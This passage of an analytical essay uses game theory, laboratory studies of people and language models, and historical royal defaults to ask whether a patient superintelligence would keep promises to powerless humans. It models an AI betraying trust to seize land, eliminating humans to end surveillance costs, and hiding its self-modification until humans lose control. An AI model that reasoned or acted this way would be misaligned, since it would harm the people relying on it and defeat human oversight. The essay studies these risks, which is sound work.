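They tested this on 72 students in Los Angeles, using a prize of 100, arms costs of 30 for each side and a loss of 30 from fighting. The threshold was therefore 30/90, or one third. The experiment varied the chance that a match would continue for another round, rather than the students' patience. Students chose to fight 27% of the time when there was no further round, 63% when the chance of one was 50%, and 66% when it was 75%. Because the game was set up so that fighting paid better in the longer matches, the result mainly shows that people follow this incentive when someone explains the payoffs to them.

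Two older theoretical papers reach similar conclusions. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that the rewards of war can compound when a stronger position today leads to a stronger one tomorrow. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, find that the waste from conflict increases with how much the two sides value the future and how fast their resources could grow. *The Costs of Conflict*, however, argues that models like McBride and Skaperdas's make peace look too fragile, because a fight between better-armed opponents should destroy more. That objection offers little reassurance for humans who cannot fight back, since taking their property might destroy almost nothing.

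It is unclear how far the argument about arms applies to powerless humans. A superintelligence with nothing to fear from them would spend nothing on guarding against them, so A would be zero, the threshold would be 1, and it would have no reason to eliminate them to save money. It might still spend money watching them, for instance to make sure they did not build a rival AI, and a patient superintelligence would then have more reason than an impatient one to eliminate them and end that expense. Humans would also get very little in peacetime under the model. The payment the weaker side can demand depends on its chance of winning a fight and its spending on arms, and if both are zero, so is the payment.

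### When the whole future of trust is worth too little

An agent that does not discount at all should be the easiest kind to deter, because a yearly loss L that never ends eventually outweighs any one-time gain G. But trust may stop being useful after N years. The losses then add up to only NL, and the agent gains by breaking its promise if G is larger, as it can when victims forgive too soon. If a grab is worth 20 years of benefits and trust will be useful for only 15, the agent ends up 5 years of benefits ahead by grabbing.

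If the land will still be there in 15 years, a patient superintelligence can do better by enjoying the benefits of trust first and then taking the land, which gives it 35 years' worth of benefits instead of 20. Even a superintelligence that doesn't discount the future may therefore only postpone its betrayal. It has less reason to wait if a rival might take the land in the meantime, or if waiting would mean giving up a lot of what the land could produce.

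The total can also be finite when trust never stops being useful. Suppose that the benefits shrink by a fixed proportion d each year, perhaps because the superintelligence gets better at doing without human help. The value of the benefits today is then L/(k + d), and keeping the promise pays if

k ≤ L/G − d.

Even with no discounting, benefits that shrink by 10% a year add up to only ten times the first year's benefits, which is less than a grab worth twenty times the first year's benefits. Compared with the same grab, benefits that shrink by 4% a year make the promise worth keeping at discount rates up to 1%. If they shrink by more than 5% a year, the promise is worth keeping only at a negative discount rate, meaning the superintelligence would have to care more about later years than about the present one.

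## Do players keep cooperating when the patience condition is met?

The patience threshold assumes that people already trust the superintelligence. Above it, the superintelligence does better by keeping their trust, but that trust may never form. If people expect it to rob them, they will produce little, so it will lose little by robbing them. Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Above the threshold, mutual trust is an equilibrium, but so is mutual distrust, however patient the players are. The economist Jean Tirole called this "an embarrassment of riches". *CoopEval* includes a proof that repeated play can support cooperation among patient enough players, but constant cheating remains an equilibrium under the same rules.

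### When cooperating is also the safer choice

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. The payoffs of 3, 1 and 5 match the ones Salib and Goldstein gave for a sale without courts, so G and L are both 2 and the patience threshold is again 0.5.

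At a δ of 0.55, a player facing grim trigger should therefore cooperate. But a player that isn't sure of the other's strategy might be facing an opponent that always cheats. The table gives the present value of the whole game for a player that uses grim trigger and for one that always cheats.

| δ | Own strategy | Other side uses grim trigger | Other side always cheats | Average if both are equally likely |
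|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Grim trigger | 6.67 | 1.22 | 3.94 |
| 0.55 | Always cheat | 6.22 | 2.22 | 4.22 |
| 0.75 | Grim trigger | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | Always cheat | 8 | 4 | 6 |

At 0.55, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player with no idea what to expect does better by cheating. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a strategy risk dominant if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either of the two strategies. At 0.75, grim trigger is both an equilibrium and risk dominant.

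The stricter threshold follows from one more quantity, X, which is what a player loses by cooperating with a cheat. Here X is 1, because the victim gets 0 instead of 1. A player using grim trigger loses X only once, since it cheats too from the second round on. Against another grim trigger, cooperating gives up G now and preserves L in every later round, which is worth δL/(1 − δ) today. At even odds, cooperating is the better choice if

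δL/(1 − δ) − G ≥ X,

which gives

δ ≥ (G + X)/(G + X + L).

In the example, this threshold is 0.6. More patient players can also cooperate despite more doubt about the other side's strategy. At a δ of 0.55, cooperating is the better choice only if the player is at least 69% sure that the other side uses grim trigger. That minimum falls to 20% at a δ of 0.75 and 6% at 0.9.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived a stricter patience threshold from formal axioms in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and the threshold predicted behaviour well in their laboratory test. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) derived the same threshold in *Prisoners' other Dilemma* by measuring how risky cooperation is compared with constant mutual cheating, which they describe as the only safe equilibrium.

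### How people play

Experimenters can't make people more patient, so they use a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues. The players know the probability, and a 75% chance of another round stands in for a δ of 0.75.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools the raw data from 15 papers of this kind, covering 2,415 people, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. People played at least seven games, usually with a new partner each time, so they could learn. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round.

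| Continuation probability | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the patience threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Above the patience threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the risk-dominance threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Above the risk-dominance threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Crossing the patience threshold raises cooperation a great deal, but only to about half. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people between the two thresholds cooperate about as rarely as people who meet only once. Even above the stricter threshold, many people cheat unless the margin is large. In one set of payoffs, the gain from cheating equaled 2.57 rounds of the benefit from mutual cooperation, and the loss from being cheated equaled 1.86 rounds, so the thresholds were 0.72 and 0.82. By the seventh game, 15% of players opened by cooperating when the continuation probability was 0.5, 20%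 at 0.75, 30% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95.

Fear of being cheated can matter more than the temptation to cheat. In one treatment with a continuation probability of 0.75, players gained only one round's benefits by cheating but lost eight rounds' worth by being cheated. Hardly anyone cooperated, although the continuation probability was above the patience threshold of 0.5. It was below the risk-dominance threshold of 0.9.

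Players also responded more to the continuation probability as they gained practice. When Roth and Murnighan had people play a single game against a programmed opponent in 1978, raising that probability from 0.105 to 0.895 raised cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that, under the conditions of the newer experiments, the same change would raise cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a person's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. In their earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation fell to low levels with experience wherever it could not be an equilibrium. The theory therefore describes practised players much better than beginners, and humanity would get no practice games with a superintelligence.

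How much a cheat loses depends partly on the strategies other players choose. In most treatments, hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally, so players who were cheated did stop cooperating. But many used tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, so they forgave a cheat as soon as it cooperated again. In one treatment, Dal Bó and Fréchette put tit-for-tat at 55% of players and grim trigger, which never forgives, at 2%. Such quick forgiveness would benefit a superintelligence that took everyone's land once and cooperated afterwards.

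A promise also involves communication, which changes when we should expect players to cooperate. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derived a separate critical discount factor for players who can communicate before choosing a strategy, and found that it helps predict cooperation in laboratory experiments.

### How language models play

Some language models respond to the chance of another round much as the theory predicts, and others ignore it. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above. Their opponents included ten fixed strategies, such as grim trigger and tit-for-tat. The prompt stated the chance that a match would end after any round, which was 10%, 25% or 75% depending on the tournament. Only the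 75% condition falls below the patience threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85%, 77% and 2% of its moves, respectively. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96%, and less cooperative competitors eliminated it in the last tournament. Each condition was run only once, so the small differences may be noise, but Gemini's drop to 2% is too large to dismiss.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) copied an experiment that Dal Bó had run on people. With their payoffs, the patience threshold is 0.54 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.67, so any cooperation should appear in the last column.

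| Player | No further round | 50% chance of another round | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Average of the six models | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 1% |

None of the models cooperated much more at 75% than at 50%. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cheated almost always, even when cooperation was both an equilibrium and risk dominant. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because always cheating is the best reply to an opponent who always cheats. Wording made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time when the prompt gave a zero chance of another round, but only 37.5% of the time when the prompt described the same game as lasting one round.

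*CoopEval* tested newer models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Cooperation between fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma stayed about the same at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This doesn't show that the models ignore the horizon, because all three probabilities are above both thresholds, which are 0.5 and 0.67 with the paper's payoffs. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) covers a wider range, with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Its agents could give up some of their own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit, and they learned about each other through gossip. Most models, especially those built for reasoning, cooperated more at higher discount factors.

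A larger change in the horizon had mixed effects on smaller models. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of seven open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model saw the same record of past play and was told either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a game about sharing a limited resource, restraint rose from 44% in the final round to 59% when another was likely. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma it rose only from 61% to 64%, although 99% is well above the patience threshold for every payoff in the paper's main experiments. These averages understate how a sensible player would respond, because in some of the records the partners had always cheated, and patience is no reason to cooperate with them.

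Models may also cooperate less when they can see more past rounds, even if the payoffs and the horizon stay the same. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared games in which a model saw the last two rounds with games in which it saw the last forty, always with a stated 99% chance of another round. The longer record lowered cooperation by 8 to 11 percentage points in models trained to follow instructions, but by only about 1 point in the same models before that training. The patience formula does not account for this effect.

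Training seems to matter at least as much as incentives. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. It also changed a lot between generations. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash). So a developer that had watched one model keep its word for years would have little basis for predicting whether its successor would.

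### From the laboratory to a superintelligence

These experiments tested only small temptations to cheat. In the games that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, cheating never gained a player more than 2.57 times the benefit lost in each later round. Salib and Goldstein's attack gains about 1,666 times the per-round loss. To meet the patience condition with a temptation that large, an experiment would need a continuation probability above 0.999, and a typical game would then last more than a thousand rounds.

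The players in a prisoner's dilemma can hurt each other equally, but powerless humans can only withhold their work or trust. The *CoopEval* games with changing partners are the closest experiment to Assadi's argument about bystanders. At a continuation probability of 0.8, models with fixed partners achieved 59% of the possible gains from cooperation, averaged over four games. With changing partners, they achieved 32% when they saw a partner's own record and 23% when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. So, at least for these models, reputation among strangers supported much less cooperation than the theory allows.

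Risk dominance affects the two sides unequally. A superintelligence has little to fear from being cheated by powerless humans, so its X is close to zero and its stricter threshold is almost the same as the basic one. The humans bear the risk. Suppose irrigating a field costs a farmer 8 and brings in 1 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth 20 today. If the superintelligence would otherwise seize the field at once, the farmer should irrigate only if the chance that it keeps its word is at least 40%. If most farmers put the chance lower, they leave their fields dry and the superintelligence has less to lose by seizing them. The same level of patience could then be enough for the promise to hold when farmers are confident, but not when they are frightened.

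Experimenters also tell all players the chance of another round, whereas people would have to guess a superintelligence's discount rate.

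## Would an advanced AI value the future less just because it is later?

A superintelligence's discount rate would depend partly on its pure time preference, the one cause of impatience that lies in its goals. Several arguments suggest that an advanced AI would have little or none, but in each one the premise is not enough to establish the conclusion.

### Goals without a date

The simplest argument that it would not is that a goal that mentions no date, like that of the paperclip-maker described earlier, gives no reason to prefer earlier results. Impatience would have to come from something extra, such as a rule that earlier paperclips count for more. Developers do want quick results, but training for speed may only teach an AI to meet deadlines. An AI could finish every report by Friday without caring less about the next century than about this one.

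However, nobody writes down the goals of today's AI systems so neatly. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to handle most kinds of intellectual work. Its goals might emerge unpredictably from its code, its makers might copy them from human brains, or programmers might choose them deliberately. The argument from undated goals applies best to goals that programmers choose. An AI that got its goals from people could also have picked up their impatience.

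Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because backups could keep it going indefinitely. Nearly all of its existence would then lie in the future, which he thinks would compel it to give later outcomes far more weight than a human does. But a long life doesn't make an agent care about the later parts of it. Suppose an AI is certain to live forever, has a pure time preference of 10% a year, and receives an endless steady income. Everything it will get after the first fifty years makes up less than 1% of the income's value to it today. And a mortal person may care a great deal about grandchildren and forests that will outlast them.

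A third argument comes from training. An AI that learns to finish projects lasting weeks has to give up early progress for later success. Developers may also correct its behaviour long after the event. If they find out in June that a report they rewarded in January was false, they can train against whatever produced it. Repeated corrections of this kind favour conduct that still looks good months later. An AI might behave this way because it cares about what happens months later, or because it has learned not to write false reports, a habit that would pass later audits without any concern for the future. Late corrections therefore allow far-sighted goals to develop but don't require them. Developers also can't make corrections over the decades or centuries that matter for a superintelligence's largest promises.

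### Goals that run out

Goals can also have an expiry date. A forum post, *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, proposes an AI that only answers questions and whose utility, the measure of how well its goals are met, falls to zero at a set date and stays there. Deceiving people to gain power takes time, and if the rewards would arrive only after that date, the AI has no reason to try.

An AI that cared only about the years before a certain date might weigh all of those years equally. It would not discount at a steady rate. If breaking a promise were worth as much to it as twenty years of being trusted, it would keep the promise while more than twenty years remained and would gain by breaking it once fewer than twenty remained. People who had watched it for decades could easily mistake it for an agent with no time preference.

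Ordinary training could accidentally make an AI value the future less. Developers usually train an AI in episodes, which are separate attempts at a task, each with its own score. An AI might come to care only about its score in the current episode, which researchers call myopia. It would then break a promise whenever doing so raised that score even slightly, no matter what it lost after the episode.

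A very steep discount rate has almost the same effect as a cut-off. If an AI's interest in a benefit halved with every day of delay, it would give a benefit due in 100 days a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. Because that weight is above zero, the AI would still take the first step towards a long-term plan if it gave up nothing by doing so. An AI that ignored all benefits past a cut-off would have no reason to take that step.

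### Would an impatient AI make itself more patient?

An AI that could rewrite itself might not keep the time preference it started with. Whether it would want to change that preference depends on how its discounting varies with delay. The discount factor δ used so far describes exponential discounting, in which each further year of delay reduces a benefit's value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply at first and more slowly as the delay grows.

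Miller and Yampolskiy illustrate the difference with an agent that divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, the agent learns that it can have a reward of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. The table adds two exponential discounters for comparison.

| How the agent discounts | On Monday: 16 on Tuesday | On Monday: 30 on Wednesday | On Tuesday: 16 at once | On Tuesday: 30 on Wednesday |
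|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + days) | 8 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 a day | 8 | 7.5 | 16 | 15 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 a day | 9.6 | 10.8 | 16 | 18 |

On Monday the hyperbolic agent wants to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. Neither exponential agent changes its mind, because each passing day divides the values it places on the two options by the same δ, so the larger value stays larger.

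A superintelligence that discounts hyperbolically could therefore make a promise it fully intended to keep and then break it. Suppose it divides benefits by one plus the number of years until they arrive, and has promised to leave a farm alone. In ten years it will have one chance to take the farm. If it does, it will gain the equivalent of five years of the benefits of trust, but lose those benefits for the following thirty years. Measured in years of those benefits, the gain is worth 0.45 today and the losses 1.28, so it plans to keep its word. When the day comes, the gain is worth 5 and the losses only 3.03, so it takes the farm. Even people who could read its intentions perfectly when it made the promise would have found no plan to break it.

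Miller and Yampolskiy argue that such an agent would object to what its future self would do. It could prevent this by changing its own preferences. From then on, it would divide each benefit by 1 + t + m, where t is the delay and m is the time since the change. If the agent in the example changes itself on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1. The 16 is now worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, so it waits for the 30.

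The repair locks in the agent's discount weights as they stood on the day of the change. With yearly periods, a year's delay halves a benefit's value if the delay starts on that day, reduces it by a fifth if it starts three years later, and by only about 1% if it starts 99 years later. An AI that repaired itself in this way would therefore grow steadily more patient. It would be most tempted to break a long promise on the day of the change and better able to resist with each year that passed.

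The AI might also leave its preferences alone. Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons. Its creators might have blocked such changes, or it might dislike changing itself. It might prefer to constrain its future self, for instance by leaving that self with less intelligence or information. It might hide its ability to change until humans had lost control of it, or be in too much of a hurry to seize resources. Finally, relativity makes clocks run at a different rate for a copy that travels near the speed of light, so "time since the change" would have no single value. An AI that constrained its future self could help humans. If it foresaw that it would be tempted to take the farm, it would have a reason to put the farm out of its own reach, which is close to what people would ask of it.

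An exponential discounter's preferences stay consistent over time. Suppose an AI that discounts at 10% a year can either break a promise to seize something worth 20, or keep it and receive a benefit of 1 a year forever, which is worth 10 to it. A version of the AI that discounted at 4% would value that benefit at 25 and keep the promise. By the present AI's standards, that choice would lose 10, so the AI has reason to prevent the change to its discount rate. Greater intelligence alone therefore wouldn't remove steep impatience, which can persist even in an agent that reasons flawlessly and can edit itself at will.

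An impatient superintelligence that wanted farmers to invest might still make itself patient. Miller and Yampolskiy, following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, note that an agent may gain by changing its goals if others can see the change and treat it better as a result. But the farmers would need some way to verify the change other than the superintelligence's promises.

### Two measures that sound like patience

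In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. The training algorithm usually multiplies a reward that arrives n steps later by a discount factor raised to the power n, the same formula as for δ. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004%.

We cannot infer the trained AI's patience from the discount factor used in training. The factor applies to each training step, such as one move in a game, and engineers choose it partly because lower values can make learning more stable. It affects which behaviour training strengthens, but the resulting AI need not have any such factor among its goals. Suppose a robot takes one step a second and trains with a factor of 0.99, so that a reward ten minutes away counts for about 0.2% as much as an immediate one. It might still learn to recharge its battery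 at every opportunity, a habit that would serve it for years. Likewise, an AI trained without discounting on one-hour tasks has learned nothing definite about how to value next year.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a figure called a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish such a task in a few minutes. The figure measures competence rather than patience. A builder who can manage a year-long project may still insist on being paid every Friday, and a patient AI may be bad at long projects. Competence does affect what patience can achieve, since an AI that can't carry out long plans gains little from caring about distant results.

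Research on time preference uses "time horizon" in another sense. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the future moment at which an agent judges the results of its choice, which is closer to the cut-off date discussed above.

### What current models choose

Researchers measure the patience of language models much as they measure people's, by offering a choice between a sum of money now and a larger one later. In *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests, each model chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and various larger amounts due in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked every question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. Across 16 models, the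 rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 4.9% for GPT-5, 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

These rates of 4% to 11% are probably not the models' own effective discount rates. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate should discount money at that rate, whatever their other preferences. The rates look more like sensible financial advice than a measure of an AI's concern for its own later goals. If they were the models' own, GPT-5 mini would keep a promise unless breaking it gained more than 26 years' worth of benefits, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would do so unless the gain exceeded about nine years' worth.

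The results were fairly steady. Giving the user any of 36 names had no significant effect in the six models tested, and the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation. When the prompt stated the user's preferred interest rate, every model tested followed it at least 94% of the time.

Other designs give very different numbers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, and scored the answers with a hyperbolic curve. A reward lost half its value after about 77 days in the human comparison group, 400 days for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 625 days for the Claude and Gemini models. These models appear several times more patient than people. But on the same curve, even the 625-day models value $100 due in a year at about $63, whereas the choices in *EconEvals* imply between $89 and $96.

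The researchers then raised the later sum to as much as twenty times the immediate one, to find the exact point at which a model would switch. Qwen3-4B's typical answer now implied that a reward lost half its value in about 56 days, making the model less patient than people. When it reasoned before answering, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that immediate access to money was useful. In another case it chose the immediate sum when the later one was $924 but chose to wait when it was $925, after almost identical reasoning. The larger Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user, agreed to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, as an exercise in self-control.

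The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than the amount of money. In a second test, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, which was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. The table shows how often five of them chose the ten-year option when the prompt set no deadline.

| Model | Six-month option listed first | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
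| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92% | 100% |

Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet mostly picked whichever option was listed second. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 consistently chose the later payment, but this took little patience, because anyone who discounts at less than about 17% a year should prefer even the smallest later payment, $100,000. GPT-5.4 was less consistent with that amount, choosing it only 62.5% of the time, but it always waited for the two larger sums.

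Some prompts added a deadline of one, two or five years, so that only the six-month option could pay out in time. Several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, chose that option in 95% to 100% of cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct chose the ten-year option, which would pay out too late, about half the time, and its choice depended almost entirely on which option was listed first. Newer and larger models seem to respond more sensibly to dates, which a model must do to have any stable time preference.

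The shape of the discounting is less settled. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), models chose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of one to sixty months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential one fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved as models grew larger, though the main analysis left out models with inconsistent choices. Because a hyperbolic curve flattens out at long delays, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

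The curve's shape alone can't support that conclusion, because a hyperbolic curve can also be very steep at the start. For an agent that divides benefits by one plus the number of years, a yearly loss that lasted for ever would eventually outweigh the gain from any grab, but if that gain were worth twenty years of benefits, this would take about 740 million years. We also can't infer much from choices over five years about how a curve behaves over centuries. The more worrying implication is that larger models may share the human tendency to change their minds as a date approaches. They may have picked it up from human writing, and training could weaken or strengthen it.

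Some models become more or less patient when instructed to, but others don't. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices between sums of around 20 cents paid a few weeks apart, and told them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both built for reasoning, shifted strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o discounted the future more heavily when told to focus on it. The two reasoning models also chose patiently when told to act as an AI, and impatiently when told that they were living through a disaster. When told to act as an AI, they may have been imitating how people describe AI.

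Emotion can also affect how models weigh money now against money later. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards particular emotions and had them choose between money today and up to about $85 later. When steered towards sadness, several models no longer reliably chose to wait more often as the reward for waiting increased.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the patience of a model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by altering its internal activity as it ran. They found a pattern of activity that separated short-term from long-term answers. Adding the pattern raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold at the best setting, and subtracting it lowered them. Stronger settings made the model's writing worse. If the method worked on far more capable models, developers could set an AI's patience to some extent, but only while they still had access to its internal workings.

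### How much patience to expect

A pure time preference near zero is plausible for an AI whose goals concern the state of the world and have no end date. If the rate were 0.1% a year and nothing else made the AI impatient, it would keep a promise even if breaking it brought a gain worth almost 1,000 years of the benefits of keeping it. Danger and the return on other investments would then affect its patience far more than pure time preference. But an AI whose goals stopped at the end of a training episode would not keep a promise that required any sacrifice. Measurements of current models rule out neither kind of AI. They record how models choose between sums of money, most of which the models will never spend.

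Averaging the possible rates of time preference would be misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a superintelligence has no pure time preference and a 10% chance that its rate is 10% a year. The average is 1%, and an AI with that rate would clearly do better to keep a promise, even if breaking it brought an immediate gain worth twenty years of the benefits of keeping it. But there is a 10% chance that the AI has the higher rate and would break the promise.

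Patience is also easy to confuse with being satisfied with little. An AI has diminishing returns to resources if each further unit matters less to it than the one before. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AIs to have diminishing returns so that humans could pay them not to rebel. In its main example, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe. To convert the $394 into a daily wage, the proposal separately assumes that the AI discounts later payments at 10% a year, which gives about ten cents a day. At 1% a year, an AI with the same taste for resources would accept about one cent a day.

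When the outcomes are certain, diminishing returns don't reduce how patient an AI must be to keep a promise. Forethought defines an AI's wealth as what it owns plus the present value of what it will receive. In the running example, a superintelligence that discounts at 10% a year has 20 if it takes the land and 10 if it keeps its promise. At 4%, it has 20 if it takes the land and 25 if it keeps its promise. However quickly its returns diminish, it prefers the larger total, so it still keeps its promise only if its discount rate is below 5%.

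Diminishing returns matter when one of the options is a gamble. An AI that might lose a rebellion would accept a small but safer payment instead, though Forethought concedes that this protection fails if the AI is almost certain to win. Returns that diminish too quickly can even favour theft. In Forethought's example, an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A superintelligence would face a similar choice if it was sure it could take a farm but doubted that people would keep trading with it.

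## Do danger and competition produce patient agents or hasty ones?

Even a superintelligence with no pure time preference will discount the future if it might lose the benefits it is waiting for. Its patience therefore depends partly on how dangerous its surroundings are and, if it has rivals, on whether competition rewards waiting or taking gains immediately.

### How danger shortens the future

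Suppose that trust brings an agent L a year, and that each year there is the same small chance, h, that the benefits end for good. After t years the chance that they are still arriving is e^(−ht). Danger therefore shrinks later benefits just as a discount rate of h would. The endless income is worth L/h, and an agent that cares about every year equally keeps its promise if this is at least G, or

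L/G ≥ h.

This is the earlier condition for k, with danger as the only cause of discounting. It assumes that the agent enjoys the whole gain at once, for example by turning stolen zinc into paperclips. Every danger to the benefits of trust then counts in full, because nothing that happens later can undo the gain. A stolen farm that yields g a year is different. A war that destroyed the superintelligence would end the harvests as well as the trust, whereas a rival that won its customers would end only the trust. Let k now be the discount rate from causes that affect both streams alike, and h the extra hazard to trust alone. The farm is worth g/k and the trust L/(k + h), so the promise is worth keeping if

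h ≤ k(L/g − 1).

If trust brings 6 units a year and the farm would bring 5, the bracket is 0.2. The promise then holds only if the extra hazard to trust is at most 0.2% a year when k is 1%, or 1% a year when k is 5%. General danger makes this promise easier to keep, because the superintelligence can't count on centuries of harvests after the trust has gone. A perfectly safe and patient superintelligence would take the farm if there were any extra hazard to trust.

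A steady loss has the same effect as a risk. An investor who pays a 2% yearly wealth tax must discount future returns by at least 2% a year, however patient they are, because the tax would take 87% of a claim that paid out in a century. A superintelligence might be in a similar position if stronger AIs took 2% a year of everything it had built on its reputation. It would then resist a one-time grab only if the grab were worth less than 50 years of the benefits of that reputation.

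Thompson expects backups to protect a digital mind from death, but they work only against some dangers. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates a person's yearly chance of dying, m, from humanity's yearly chance of extinction, M. Someone who cares only about their own life has a discount factor of (1 − M)(1 − m). In a population of constant size, someone who cares equally about their descendants has a discount factor of 1 − M, because births offset individual deaths but not extinction.

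The same arithmetic applies to an AI with many copies. Suppose each copy has a 10% yearly chance of failing by itself, and there is a 1% chance that all of them fail together. A copy that cared only about itself would have a δ of 0.89 and would make a grab worth 20 years of benefits, while one that cared only about the goals all the copies share would have a δ of 0.99 and would not. Backups help if the AI doesn't mind which copy survives, but not against a flaw in the code that every copy runs.

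Growiec and Prettner also stress that people act on the danger they believe in, which may differ from the real danger. A superintelligence that wrongly expected to be destroyed would break promises as readily as one that was right. The "paradox" Growiec and Prettner describe is that people who come to believe extinction is likely discount the future more, and so have less reason to pay for preventing it, unless they expect the spending to reduce the danger itself.

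### Kings at war

Kings who borrowed from their subjects were in a similar position to a superintelligence, because lenders had little power to make them repay. Kings still had an incentive to repay, since a reputation for defaulting would make it harder to borrow again. But North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that this incentive was often too weak in wartime. Wars in early modern Europe grew more expensive and threatened rulers' survival. A ruler who might soon lose the throne discounted the future heavily, so he valued keeping the lenders' money more than being able to borrow later.

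North and Weingast's main case is England under the Stuart kings, who inherited debts from Elizabeth I's war with Spain. Elizabeth had sold a quarter of the Crown's lands, James I sold another quarter, and Charles I the rest. These lands brought in about half of the Crown's yearly revenue when the Stuarts took the throne, so every sale made later deficits worse. In 1604–5 James forced his subjects to lend him £111,891 for a year, and in December 1609 he still owed £20,363 of it. England had made peace with Spain in 1604, so the late repayment fits a chronic shortage of money better than a fear of defeat. For defaults during wars, they rely on earlier historians.

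Kings also broke promises for reasons other than a short horizon. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. The Jews' willingness to lend was then worth less to him, so L had fallen, and he might have robbed them however patient he was.

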